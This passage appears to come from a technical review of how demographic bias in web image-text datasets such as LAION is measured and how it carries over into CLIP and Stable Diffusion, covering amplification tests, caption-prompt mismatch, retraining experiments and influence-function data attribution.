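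The team also searched for associations without choosing the words in advance. A captioning model wrote a new description of each person, and a neural network sorted the descriptions into recurring features, which the researchers matched to about 2,400 topics. Weapons and the military ranked high for Middle Eastern men, while pregnancy and flowers ranked high for white women. The captioning model's own tendencies may influence the list. One odd result is that "Curling" is the second-strongest topic for Black women, most likely because the descriptions mention curly hair.

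### A smaller audit of LAION-5B

The 2026 audit of LAION-5B by Dominguez-Catena and colleagues had a much smaller budget. They sampled about a million links from the English and multilingual parts, retrieved 464,161 images, and analysed every face of at least 48 pixels with two existing classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace.

| | LAION-400M annotations | LAION-5B audit |
|---|---|---|
| Images retrieved | 375.7 million, 91% of all links | 464,161, 46% of the sampled links |
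| What the software labels | Whole people, at least 30 pixels | Faces, at least 48 pixels |
| People labelled | 199.9 million | 79,902 |
| Classifiers | Trained on this corpus, with an "unclear" option | Two existing face classifiers |
| Men, among those with a gender label | About 55% | 57–61% (FairFace), over 70% (DeepFace) |
| White people, among those with a race label | Over 55% | 50–60% |

The two audits' estimates agree on the share of white people and, except for DeepFace's, roughly agree on the share of men. The sampling margin of error in the LAION-5B audit is about half a percentage point, while its two classifiers differ by ten points or more. Downloading more images would therefore do almost nothing to improve the estimate of the overall gender share, and checking the classifiers against human labels would help far more.

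A sample of 464,161 images is enough to describe the whole corpus, but comparing a generator's carpenters with the carpenters in its training data requires a much larger set or a targeted search of the captions. A word that appears in one caption out of 100,000 would turn up about five times in that sample, but nearly 3,800 times in the LAION-400M download. Missing images could also bias the smaller audit. If news sites remove old pictures sooner than shops do, for example, the surviving half will contain too few politicians and too many fashion models.

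Dominguez-Catena and colleagues measured associations with Ducher's Z, which compares a link with the strongest one possible. Let $p_g$ be the share of people in a group, $p_y$ the share with some attribute and $p_{gy}$ the share with both. For a positive link,

$$Z = \frac{p_{gy} - p_g p_y}{\min(p_g, p_y) - p_g p_y}.$$

Men and anger scored 0.42, so the excess of angry men was 42% of the largest excess possible given the numbers of men and angry faces. Women and happiness scored 0.19. Women were over-represented among people in their twenties, at 0.35, and older women were scarce. Middle Eastern women scored −0.32 on a version of the scale for negative links, which ends at −1. The emotion classifier is right only about two thirds of the time on its standard test and was trained on face datasets that may contain the same stereotypes, so part of the link between men and anger could come from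 the classifier.

The choice of measure can change which group a word is more strongly linked to. Suppose that men are 54% of the people in LAION-400M with a clear gender and that Middle Eastern people are 3% of those with a clear race. The share of men could rise by at most 85%, at which point every crime image would show a man, so an increase of 57% is two thirds of the maximum. The share of Middle Eastern people could rise more than thirtyfold, so an increase of 206% is only 6% of the maximum. Crime words are therefore more strongly linked to Middle Eastern people by relative change, but to men by Ducher's Z, which measures the increase as a fraction of its maximum. Relative change is closer to how a small group is portrayed, while Ducher's Z is closer to how well the word predicts who is in the picture.

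### Comparing the data with the models

Earlier work had mostly compared model bias with employment statistics, because nobody had labelled an entire training corpus. With labels for LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues could test how well bias in the data predicts bias in the models. They took several thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept those that appear in at least 100 captions, which left 2,261 words from one list and 356 from another. For each word, they collected the images that show only men or only women and defined the data bias as the share showing women.

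CLIP doesn't draw pictures, so its bias has to come from its vectors. Let $F$ be a set of images of women, $M$ a set of images of men and $c$ the word. The score is

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in F}\cos(x,c) - \text{mean}_{y \in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{std}_{w \in F \cup M}\cos(w,c)}.$$

If "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.24 to images of women and 0.22 to images of men, and the standard deviation over all the images is 0.02, then $d$ is 1. A positive $d$ means CLIP places the word closer to images of women.

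The team gave two versions of Stable Diffusion the prompt "A picture of a…" with each of 3,710 words. They aimed for 100 usable images per word from each version, or 742,000 in total. An image was usable if it showed exactly one person, whom a vision-language model labelled male or female. If too few images qualified, the team generated more, up to 500 per word. They measured the generator's bias as the share of women in the usable images.

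They then fitted a straight line that predicts model bias from data bias. The quality of the fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the model's bias for word $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the line's prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average over all words. It equals 1 if every word lies on the line and 0 if the line does no better than the average. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, $R^2$ was between 0.57 and 0.71 depending on which photographs stood for men and women, with the best fit for photographs from LAION itself. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, it was 0.64 and 0.63.

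This is strong evidence that words which appear with more women in the data also tend to produce more women in the output, because chance could not produce such a fit over more than two thousand words. Predictions for a single word are still imprecise. With an $R^2$ of 0.64, the typical error is 60% of the standard deviation of the generated shares of women across words. If that standard deviation is 30 percentage points, predictions will typically be off by 18 points.

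### What a good fit leaves open

The paper's summary says that the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias in these models. A reader could easily take this to mean that 60–70% of the bias comes from the data, or that the models reproduce the data's skew at about its original size. $R^2$ measures neither. It depends on how well the data ranks and spaces the words, and it is unaffected if a model stretches every skew or shifts every share in the same direction. All three models in this invented example fit their training data perfectly:

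| Women in the training images | Faithful model | Model that stretches every skew by half | Model that draws 15 points fewer women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 45% |
| 80% | 80% | 95% | 65% |
| **Slope** | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Intercept** | 0 | −25 | −15 |
| **$R^2$** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The slope shows the stretching, and the intercept helps show the shift. An audit of amplification needs both, with bias in the data and bias in the output measured in the same units. This is possible with Stable Diffusion's results, where both are percentages, but not with CLIP's, because its score $d$ is in standard deviations and no value of it corresponds to "60% women".

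Stable Diffusion 1.1 predates the long fine-tuning on images with high aesthetic scores, and version 1.4 includes it. Their $R^2$ values are almost the same, but fine-tuning could still have changed the skew. If it had lowered the share of women in every occupation by ten percentage points, $R^2$ would not have changed.

The detailed results suggest that Stable Diffusion both stretches the gender shares in its data and shifts them towards men. Girrbach and colleagues think its curve is S-shaped, with shares in the data pushed towards 0% or 100% in the output. But many words that appear mostly with women in the data still produced mostly men, as the last column of the table shows. A single slope would average over these effects, so an auditor should also plot the curve. More flexible curves improved $R^2$ by only one to three points, and the team sees more promise in indirect links. If "welder"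 often appears in captions near "helmet", and "helmet" appears mostly with men, a model might connect welders with men more strongly than the direct count predicts.

Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M. The researchers expected the two datasets to be similar, and their overall shares of men and white people do look alike. But hateful captions rose between the two, and similar overall shares don't guarantee similar shares for each occupation. The CLIP result avoids this problem because those models were trained on LAION-400M.

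Even for CLIP, the fit doesn't prove that these images caused the bias. Most web datasets probably link nurses with women, so counts from a dataset that wasn't used to train a model might predict its bias nearly as well. Stable Diffusion's text encoder could also contribute the same associations. Separating these explanations requires comparing models, as in a comparison of 131 versions of CLIP, or retraining on altered data.

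For race, the results were inconclusive because too few images paired the chosen words with people who are not white. If a word appears in 100 usable captions and 7% of the people are Black, the measured data bias depends on seven people, and one mislabelled person changes it noticeably. The fit between bias in the data and bias in CLIP was also poor for the 59 crime words and 42 personality traits that the team tested separately. Nearly all the crime words were associated more with men in both the data and CLIP, but the strengths of the two associations were only weakly related.

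To make a generator show women in 30% of its pictures of an occupation, a developer would need to know the slope and intercept. The training data would need to be 37% women for the second model in the table and 45% for the third. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, lists reaching such a target as an open problem. It argues that matching the share in the data to the target is not enough, and that no current training method produces the desired result.

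### When the corpus is secret

If a developer has not released its training data, an auditor can study an open dataset from a similar source instead. Girrbach and colleagues ran their classifiers on CC12M, a separate web collection of 12 million image-text pairs, and found a mix of people similar to that in LAION-400M, with somewhat more white people and more images of men and women together. This suggests that English-language web datasets have similar overall skews. It is weaker evidence about recent generators, because their developers process the data much more heavily.

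Another approach is to train a model on open data, such as the CommonPool dataset from *DataComp* (2023), and study that model instead. The experimenter then knows exactly what the training data contains and can change it. CommonPool's developers blurred faces to protect privacy, but models trained on the blurred images still classified gender and race well above chance, perhaps from hair, clothing and setting. These models also misclassified about one in five Black men as women.

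Developers could also publish counts without publishing images. A table of the number of men and women in each occupation, and the classifier's error rates, would be enough to calculate a slope and an intercept. Google researchers have labelled gender and occupation in a billion pairs from WebLI, an internal dataset, but according to Girrbach and colleagues, they released neither the labels nor enough detail to reproduce them. Birhane and colleagues argue that such self-audits are less credible than independent ones. As a compromise, an outside auditor could supply the labelling code and a list of occupations, and the developer could run the code and return only the totals.

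The share of women in the training data can't be worked out from a generator's output alone. If a generator draws women in 35% of its pictures of an occupation, their share of the training pictures for that occupation would be 35% for the model in the table that reproduces the training share, 40% for the one that exaggerates skews and 50% for the one that shifts them.

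## Testing whether a generator exaggerates its training data

The straight-line fit from Girrbach and colleagues can't show whether a generator's output is more biased than its training data. To test for this bias amplification, an auditor has to compare the share of women in the training images for each occupation with the share in the generated images. Seshadri and colleagues did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and concluded that most of the apparent amplification came from a mismatch between training captions and test prompts. Both models date from 2022, so the numbers may not hold for current generators, but the method works for any model whose training captions can be searched.

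### The first comparison

The team chose 62 occupations, searched the captions in the English part of LAION-5B for each one, and drew a random sample of 500 images per occupation. They then generated 500 images per occupation with each of four neutral prompts: "A photo of the face of a…", "A portrait photo of a…", "A photo of a… smiling" and "A photo of a… at work". They used software to keep only images with a single face. CLIP labelled each face as a man's or a woman's, and the team dropped images where its confidence was below 90%. As a check, seven people labelled 200 images, and CLIP's labels matched their majority vote on 98%.

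As before, $G$ and $T$ are the percentages of women in the generated and training images, and the amplification is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|.$$

Women made up 20.6% of the sampled training images of engineers and 2.6% of the images generated from the first prompt. These shares are 29.4 and 47.4 points away from an even split, so the amplification is 47.4 − 29.4 = 18 points. The average amplification across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points for version 1.4 and 12.07 for version 1.5.

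### How gender words distort the comparison

Seshadri and colleagues explain the problem with a simplified example. Suppose a generator draws women in 10% of its pictures of engineers, while women appear in 25% of the training images with "engineer" in the caption. These shares are 40 and 25 points below an even split, so the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. But some of those captions state a gender, with words such as "female engineer" or "he", and the prompt does not. In the study's preprint, women appear in 40% of the images whose captions state a gender and in 10% of the rest. When the generator is compared only with images whose captions lack gender words, as the prompt does, the amplification is 40 − 40 = 0.

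The two groups of captions differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions state the gender of 68% of the female mechanics in the training data, but only 30% of the male ones. Women are 88 of the 500 sampled mechanics, or 17.6%. At those rates, dropping the captions with gender words would remove about 60 of the 88 women and 124 of the 412 men, leaving a sample that is about 9% women. The first prompt produced 1.6% women, so the amplification for mechanics would fall from 16 percentage points to about 7.

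The network trains on images paired with captions, so it can learn to associate "female mechanic" with pictures of women and "mechanic" alone almost entirely with pictures of men. A prompt that doesn't specify gender then matches only the second pattern.

### Making the texts comparable

To correct for this, the team removed every caption with a gendered noun, a gendered pronoun or a first name that software could classify as male or female. This left an average of 202 of the 500 captions per occupation, and the amplification fell to 8.66 points.

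Captions also differ from prompts in their subject matter. Many captions with "president" are about the heads of companies and associations, but when prompted for a president, Stable Diffusion usually draws a head of state, often an American one. The team therefore replaced the random sample with nearest neighbours, the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. They measured closeness with SBERT, a separate text encoder, because CLIP's own associations could have influenced the choice. The captions selected for "president" included "Official Portrait of President Ronald Reagan". Using nearest neighbours alone reduced the amplification to 6.76 points, and both corrections together reduced it to 4.35.

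They also tried the reverse, keeping the original random sample and using its captions as prompts, with ten images for each.

| Training captions | Text given to the generator | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Without gender words | Four short prompts | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Nearest neighbours | Four short prompts | 6.76 | 6.01 |
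| Nearest neighbours without gender words | Four short prompts | 4.35 | 3.59 |
| All that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 | |
| Without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 | |

The 0.68 is less impressive than it looks because about 60% of the captions state a gender. The generator drew the stated gender 98% of the time for those captions, so they could show almost no amplification. The 2.05 is more informative because it comes from the same kind of captions as the 8.66 in the second row, and the main difference is the text given to the generator. Changing that text removed about three quarters of the amplification.

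The low figures don't depend on the generator having memorised its captions. When a language model paraphrased the captions first, the figures were 0.69 for all captions and 2.49 for those without gender words.

But even captions without gender words can strongly hint at gender, such as a training caption that describes a "muscular bearded athlete". A generator that follows this caption will draw a man, as the training image does, so such captions can't test how it behaves when the text doesn't imply a gender. The fourth row comes closer to testing that, and some amplification remains there.

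### What the corrections do not explain

The average was 4.35 points, but amplification varied widely between prompts. With both corrections, it was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of", 3.06 for "smiling", 4.05 for "at work" and 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". Only the results for "at work" and "a portrait photo of" were statistically significant, but a test on a few dozen occupations could easily miss a small effect for the other two prompts.

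The word "portrait" seems to shift the output towards men across the occupations as a whole. In the published figures for version 1.4, women average 45% of the training images across the 62 occupations, 45% of the output for the first prompt, and 29% for the portrait prompt. The formula can't distinguish a general shift like this from an exaggeration of existing skews. Most of the occupations are majority male in the training data, so a shift towards men raises their amplification scores.

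For a single occupation, the choice of prompt can reverse the result. Women make up 29.2% of the training images of attorneys:

| Prompt | Women in generated images | Amplification against all captions |
|---|---|---|
| A photo of the face of an attorney | 42.8% | −13.6 |
| A portrait photo of an attorney | 9.4% | +19.8 |
| A photo of an attorney smiling | 43.1% | −13.9 |
| A photo of an attorney at work | 65.1% | Excluded |

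The last prompt has no score because the output leans towards women while the data leans towards men, and the study leaves out such reversals. Nine occupations reversed on every prompt with version 1.4. For example, women are 65.2% of the supervisors in the training images but at most 18.3% of those in the generated images.

The exclusion follows from the definition, but it removes many of the cases where the generator's output differs most from its training data. In the first comparison, 14 of the 62 occupations reversed on the face prompt. Their generated shares differ from their training shares by 30 points on average, compared with 12 points for the 48 that remain. Putting them back into the formula would raise the average for that prompt only from 10.24 to about 10.8 points. Surgeons went from 30.2% women in the data to 82.5% in the output, a change of 52 points, but they would score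 only 12.7 because the formula measures how far a share is from 50%, regardless of which side it is on. An auditor who copies the method should also report the average of $|G - T|$ and list the reversals.

CLIP also complicates the test because it both labelled the faces and encoded the prompts. Its 98% agreement with human labels on 200 images makes large labelling errors unlikely overall, but the sample is too small to check each of the 62 occupations. Its effect as the prompt encoder is harder to account for, because CLIP's own associations could make the output more skewed than LAION's images. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from other causes. Sampling settings may also contribute, since *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) found that some of them change a diffusion model's bias without retraining.

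### A comparison that found more amplification

An earlier study, *Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023), compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 1.83 million LAION images covering about 150 occupations. It selected the LAION images differently, ignoring captions and searching for images whose CLIP vectors were close to the vector for a prompt such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter". The researchers then used each occupation's prompt to generate 250 images, and labelled both sets with the FairFace classifier.

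The generator amplified the skew for 56% of occupations, reduced it for 22% and reproduced it to within four points for the other 22%. For an occupation with 30% women, a sample of 250 images from a perfectly faithful generator would fall outside that four-point range by chance about one time in six. But these chance errors would go in either direction about equally often, so they can't explain why amplification was so much more common than reduction.

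Searching with CLIP could bias the baseline in either direction. If CLIP places pictures of men closer to "firefighter" than pictures of women, the search returns too many men, and the generator's amplification looks smaller than it is. A low similarity threshold could instead make the baseline too balanced by letting in pictures of people who aren't firefighters. Friedrich and colleagues set a low threshold so that the search would not miss the under-represented gender.

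The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. An image search ignores captions, so its results include pictures captioned "female firefighter" along with the rest. That makes the Friedrich study similar to the first comparison by Seshadri and colleagues, which also found widespread amplification. By the same four-point rule, the face prompt amplified the skew for 36 of the 48 occupations they kept. Friedrich and colleagues did not correct for gendered captions, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that such a correction removes much of the amplification.

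### Tests on small datasets with known labels

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, call the evidence from these two studies inconclusive, because a caption search can miss relevant images and an image search relies on CLIP. They avoided both problems by training their own diffusion models on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 labels each. The models received no text and used no guidance. The same classifier then labelled 10,000 generated faces and a held-out set of real ones, so that its errors would affect both sets similarly.

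The share changed by an average of only 0.71 percentage points for attributes with a clear boundary, such as "Male" and "Eyeglasses", and by 3.25 points for gradual attributes, such as "Young" and "Smiling". Many faces are close to the classifier's dividing line between "young" and "not young", so a slight change in the images can alter many labels. The result suggests that diffusion training doesn't exaggerate gender much by itself.

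Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, reached a different conclusion. They trained models on the same dataset, CelebA, and varied the number of encoding blocks, the stages that compress an image into a more abstract form. Men are 41.68% of the people in CelebA, but they were 40.33% of the output from a model with two blocks, 37.22% with four and 28.85% with six. By Seshadri and colleagues' formula, the six-block model amplified the skew towards women by 12.8 points. A two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one produced 40.85% men, which suggests that depth rather than size caused the amplification.

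These results can both be right. Zhang and colleagues changed the width of their networks, not the depth, and found that a wider model followed the data more closely. Together the studies suggest that how closely a model follows its data depends on its architecture, so neither can show how much of Stable Diffusion's remaining amplification comes from its network. They also leave out the text encoder and the prompt, which matter most in the caption mismatch.

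### Two ways to read the result

Seshadri and colleagues' result suggests that Stable Diffusion mostly reproduces the gender shares in training images whose captions resemble the prompt, but that people who write short prompts still see images more skewed than the training data. Women are about one in five of the engineers in the sampled training images, but a user who asked for "a photo of the face of an engineer" would see women in about one in forty images.

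The first reading is more useful for identifying the cause, and it suggests that developers should look at how captions mention gender as well as how many women appear in the images. Adding pictures captioned "female engineer" might barely change the results for the prompt "engineer", because the network can associate the new pictures with the longer phrase. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use.

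The second reading describes what users receive, whichever baseline is chosen. Selecting similar captions can hide part of the problem. Once the training sample for "president" consists mainly of American heads of state, an all-male output no longer counts as amplification, but the generator has still narrowed a word with several meanings to a meaning that almost excludes women. An audit should therefore report the comparison with all captions to measure what users see, and the comparison with matched captions to test how faithfully the model learned.

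### The missing test on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the caption-matching study on a current generator. The main obstacle is that the developers of models such as FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image have not released their training images and captions. Several newer studies report "bias amplification", but they compare the output with workforce statistics rather than with the training data.

Gupta and Brown subtract women's share of the US workforce from women's share of the output, and report an average "amplification gap" of −27.1 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −20.4 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Apart from the doubts about their gender labels, this gap can't show whether a model exaggerates its training data, because it compares the output with the workforce. Any shortfall of women relative to the workforce also counts as amplification, so a model that drew women as 60% of nurses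 would have a large negative gap, even though its nurses would be closer to an even split than real ones are.

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) covers 75 professions and finds that men's share of the generated images correlates with their share of the workforce at 0.87, and that the images exaggerate the imbalance. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) finds that in occupations where most workers are women, Flux models more often enlarge that majority than shrink it, while Stable Diffusion models more often shrink it. The difference could come from the companies' training data, the models or later tuning.

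A replication would also have to account for captioning models, which now write much of the training text and may mention gender far more consistently than web pages do. If nearly every caption included "a man" or "a woman", few training examples would resemble a neutral prompt, and the matched baseline would rest on very little data. But systems that expand a user's short prompt before generating may reduce the mismatch between prompts and captions.

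Some newer models are still very sensitive to prompt wording, while others are not. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) generated 100 images for each combination of five hospital jobs and five versions of a portrait prompt, and labelled them by hand. FLUX.1-dev drew men in 5% of its "beautiful" portraits of surgeons and 67% of its "corporate" ones. Qwen-Image drew every surgeon as a man in all five versions. Its training data may contain almost no women in images with similar captions, or the model may have stopped drawing women as surgeons at a later stage. Outsiders can't tell which without access to the training data.

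## Testing what causes the bias: comparing models, retraining and data attribution

To tell whether a skew comes from a generator's training images, its text encoder or something else, researchers need to know how the output would have differed if one of these had been changed.

Retraining gives the strongest evidence because the experimenter changes one factor and keeps the rest the same. Few researchers can afford to retrain a large generator, so many compare existing models instead. This evidence is weaker because the models differ in several ways at once. Data attribution estimates the results of retraining mathematically. It can point to particular training images, but its estimates need checking against real retraining.

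### Comparing 131 versions of CLIP

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared 131 CLIP models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. The models span 26 training datasets and 55 architectures, and have between 102 million and 5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

They measured bias with embedding association tests. Each test has two sets of items that stand for groups, such as photographs of white and Black Americans, and two sets that stand for attributes, here 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words or images. For one photograph $w$, the score is its average similarity to the pleasant items $A$ minus its average similarity to the unpleasant items $B$:

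$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b).$$

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation over both groups, similar to Girrbach and colleagues' measure of bias in CLIP. Ghate and colleagues ran 26 such tests on each model, covering race, gender and age, and also flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons, where nearly everyone shares the same associations.

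A regression then predicted the 3,406 effect sizes from the family of the training dataset, the architecture, the number of parameters and the size of the dataset. Only the dataset family made a significant difference. Effect sizes were 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION data than for models trained on CC12M, whose developers had replaced people's names with a "person" token. They were 0.35 higher for models trained on OpenAI's original data and 0.61 higher for models trained on DFN data, which DFN's developers had built by using a neural network to select high-quality pairs from CommonPool. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering data for performance tends to increase bias.

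The regression is weaker evidence about social bias than it looks, because eight of the 26 tests don't involve people. Models that do better on standard tasks also link flowers and instruments more strongly with pleasantness, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. DFN data produces very accurate models, so part of its 0.61 in the regression may come from the tests on flowers and weapons. The correlation between gender bias and performance was negative in two of the four combinations of text and images. The gender test also counts a model as biased when it places women closer than men to pleasant items, which differs from placing "doctor" closer to men.

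Training length is another possible confound. Developers who choose a carefully filtered dataset may also train for longer, and the regression does not control for this. The regression also treats the 26 scores from one model as separate observations, which makes the dataset effects look more certain than they are. The finding that architecture matters little applies to a narrow range of designs, since all the text encoders and all but 17 of the image encoders were transformers.

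The evidence on filtering is mixed too. Models trained on DataComp, another filtered selection from CommonPool, scored 0.36 above the reference. The CommonPool family scored slightly higher, at 0.40 above, but it also includes filtered versions. Hong and colleagues provide more direct evidence that filtering can add to a skew. In their count, a CLIP filter raised the surplus of men in CommonPool.

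### Balanced images with biased prompt vectors

Bias in CLIP's text vectors matters for image generation only if it changes the pictures. In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) first tested for a link in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and found a mild correlation across 146 professions between CLIP's gender bias for the profession's name and the share of men in the pictures. The correlation could also come from LAION's images, which contain similar stereotypes.

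The researchers therefore trained their own small diffusion model on 36,000 images. The images showed nurses, philosophers and people with no stated occupation, with 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each category. The researchers generated them with Stable Diffusion, always prompting for white people with black hair so that the men and women would differ in little besides gender.

The prompts were word vectors learned from news text, in which "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.44 to "woman" and 0.26 to "man". For "philosopher", the similarities are 0.18 to "woman" and 0.29 to "man", and "person" is about equally close to both. Half of the training images for "nurse" showed women, so any gender skew in the generated nurses had to come from something other than an imbalance in those images.

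The model's pictures measured only 64 by 64 pixels, and many were too poor to label. Two reviewers sorted the usable ones by hand:

| Prompt | Usable images out of 170 | Women | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 109 | 59.6% | 50–69% |
| Person | 139 | 50.4% | 42–59% |
| Philosopher | 130 | 44.6% | 36–53% |

Both occupations lean in the predicted direction, but the range for nurses barely excludes an even split and the range for philosophers includes it. Comparing the two occupations is a somewhat better test, because a general tendency to draw or label people as women would affect both. The difference is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 13.

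The labelling could still have influenced this result. The reviewers dropped 36% of the nurse pictures but only 24% of the philosopher pictures, and they could see from the scrubs and library shelves which prompt each picture came from.

Kuchlous and colleagues also prove a theorem about how biased vectors can lead to biased pictures. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the vectors for "nurse" and "female nurse", and suppose that the network's output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two prompt vectors. If $T$ is the length of the sampling process, the probability of any outcome, such as drawing a woman, differs between the two prompts by at most

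$$\sqrt{T}\,L\,\delta.$$

If this limit is 0.05 and "female nurse" always produces a woman, "nurse" must produce one at least 95% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the vectors would have to be extremely close for the limit to be this small. $L$ also depends on training. A network that fitted balanced data perfectly would show men in half of its images of nurses, however close the vectors were, and its $L$ would be large enough to allow this. Biased vectors therefore do the most harm when training has not made the network respond differently to similar prompts.

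A shift of about ten points is also small beside the 99% of nurses that Kolli and colleagues found to be women in four current generators. To compare the encoder's effect with that of the images, an experimenter would have to vary both. Such an experiment might give these shares of women among generated nurses (the numbers are invented):

| Training images of nurses | Neutral prompt vectors | Biased prompt vectors |
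|---|---|---|
| 50% women | 50% | 60% |
| 80% women | 80% | 88% |

Here the biased vectors add 8 to 10 points and the skewed images add 28 to 30. Kuchlous and colleagues tested only the combination of balanced images and biased vectors. Each combination would also need several training runs from different random starting points, because two runs on the same data can give different shares.

### Balanced faces with no text

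Testing a face generator that takes no text prompt removes the encoder from the experiment. In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) trained one on 28,760 faces from FairFace, of which 57.5% were labelled White and the rest Black. In the output, 66% of the faces were White. They generated as many faces as they had trained on, so the margin of error is about half a point, and their race classifier was right on 97% of real photographs. Neither source of error easily explains a shift of 8.5 points, unless the classifier did much worse on generated faces. With FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr, the share of women rose from 55.3% in the training data to 58% in the output.

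They then trained models on balanced subsets of 300 to 10,000 faces. The models trained on race-balanced subsets produced mostly White faces, and the skew was strongest at 5,000 and 10,000 faces. The gender results were more erratic. The FFHQ models produced more women than men at 300 and 10,000 faces but more men at 1,000, while the FairFace models produced more women than men, by a margin that widened as the subsets grew.

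In *Gaussian Harmony*, Pal, Kannan and colleagues (2023) also found that balanced training data did not produce a balanced mix of faces. Their training sets were half men and half women, half under and half over 40, or one third each White, Black and other. The models trained on FairFace produced too many men, young people and White people, and those trained on FFHQ produced too many women and young people. For balanced FairFace data, these results agree with Perera and Patel's on race but not on gender. The two studies used different selections of faces, and chance differences between training runs may also have contributed to the disagreement.

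Poor training explains at least part of the results for small datasets. Perera and Patel measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images resemble the training images more closely. Their diffusion models scored between 89 and 106 when trained on 5,000 or 10,000 race-balanced faces, the sizes at which the skew was worst. Generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator trained against a second network, scored between 17 and 28 on the same data, and their output stayed close to its racial balance.

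The smallest diffusion models also copied some training faces more often than others, which shifts each group's share of the generated images even without a bias toward any group. Pal and colleagues' balanced models had much better image-quality scores, between 19 and 31, so poor images are a less likely explanation for their results. But Zhang and colleagues found almost no such shift in gender shares with a larger set of faces.

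Another approach is to build a known bias into the training data and see what happens to it. *How I Met Your Bias* trained small diffusion models on digits with a colour bias and on faces in which age and gender were correlated. Its researchers knew the exact strength of each association in the training data, which nobody knows for a prompt such as "lawyer" in LAION-5B.

These experiments show that biased vectors and imperfect training can each produce a skew from balanced images. They can't measure how much either contributes in a commercial generator, which learns from billions of images captioned with full sentences. Such a generator may fit common prompts much better than a small model, which would weaken both effects, but it may still have few examples of rare occupations. OpenAI's comparison of two generators, one trained on data that had passed through a content filter and one on unfiltered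 data, is more informative about real systems because both were large and only the data differed.

### Estimating the effect of one image

Retraining shows the effect of a change the experimenter chose in advance. Data attribution estimates how removing any one training image would change the output, so it could also find causes that nobody had suspected. The best-known approach uses influence functions, which *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) adapted to image generators.

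Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's parameters and $\ell(\theta, x_n)$ for the training error on image $x_n$. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average error over $N$ images,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell(\theta, x_n).$$

Now reduce the weight of image $x_j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta, x_j)$ instead. At the new minimum, the slope in every direction is zero:

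$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(\theta, x_j).$$

The new minimum is close to the old one, where the slope of $\mathcal{L}$ was zero. The slope there is therefore approximately $H(\theta - \theta^*)$, where the matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how steeply the average error curves upward in each direction. Substituting this and solving for the change in the parameters gives

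$$\theta - \theta^* \approx \varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta^*, x_j).$$

Removing the image completely means setting $\varepsilon = 1/N$. For any quantity $m(\theta)$ that depends smoothly on the parameters, the predicted change is then

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta^*, x_j).$$

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, the share of women it draws. Let $x_n$ be 1 for a training image of a woman and 0 for a man, and let the error on each image be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x_n)^2$. With three women in ten images, training gives $\theta^* = 0.3$, and $H$ is 1. Removing one woman should change the share by $\tfrac{1}{10}(0.3 - 1) = -0.07$, to 23%. Retraining on the other nine images would give 2/9, or 22.2%. If all three women are removed, the formula predicts 9% instead of zero, because it adds up the separate effects and ignores how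 each removal changes the effect of the next.

### The K-FAC approximation

For a generator with 274 million parameters, $H$ would have about 75 quadrillion entries, far too many to compute. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore approximate it with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). They first replace $H$ with a simpler matrix, computed as if the network's output were a linear function of its parameters. K-FAC then ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block per layer, and approximates each block by combining two much smaller matrices. One comes from the layer's inputs and the other from the slopes of the error at its outputs.

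For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. Inverting the small matrices separately also avoids most of the computation.

TRAK, a competing method, compresses the slopes with random projections and uses a cruder substitute for $H$. A variant, D-TRAK, replaces the training error with a different quantity, a change that has no theoretical justification but often gives better results.

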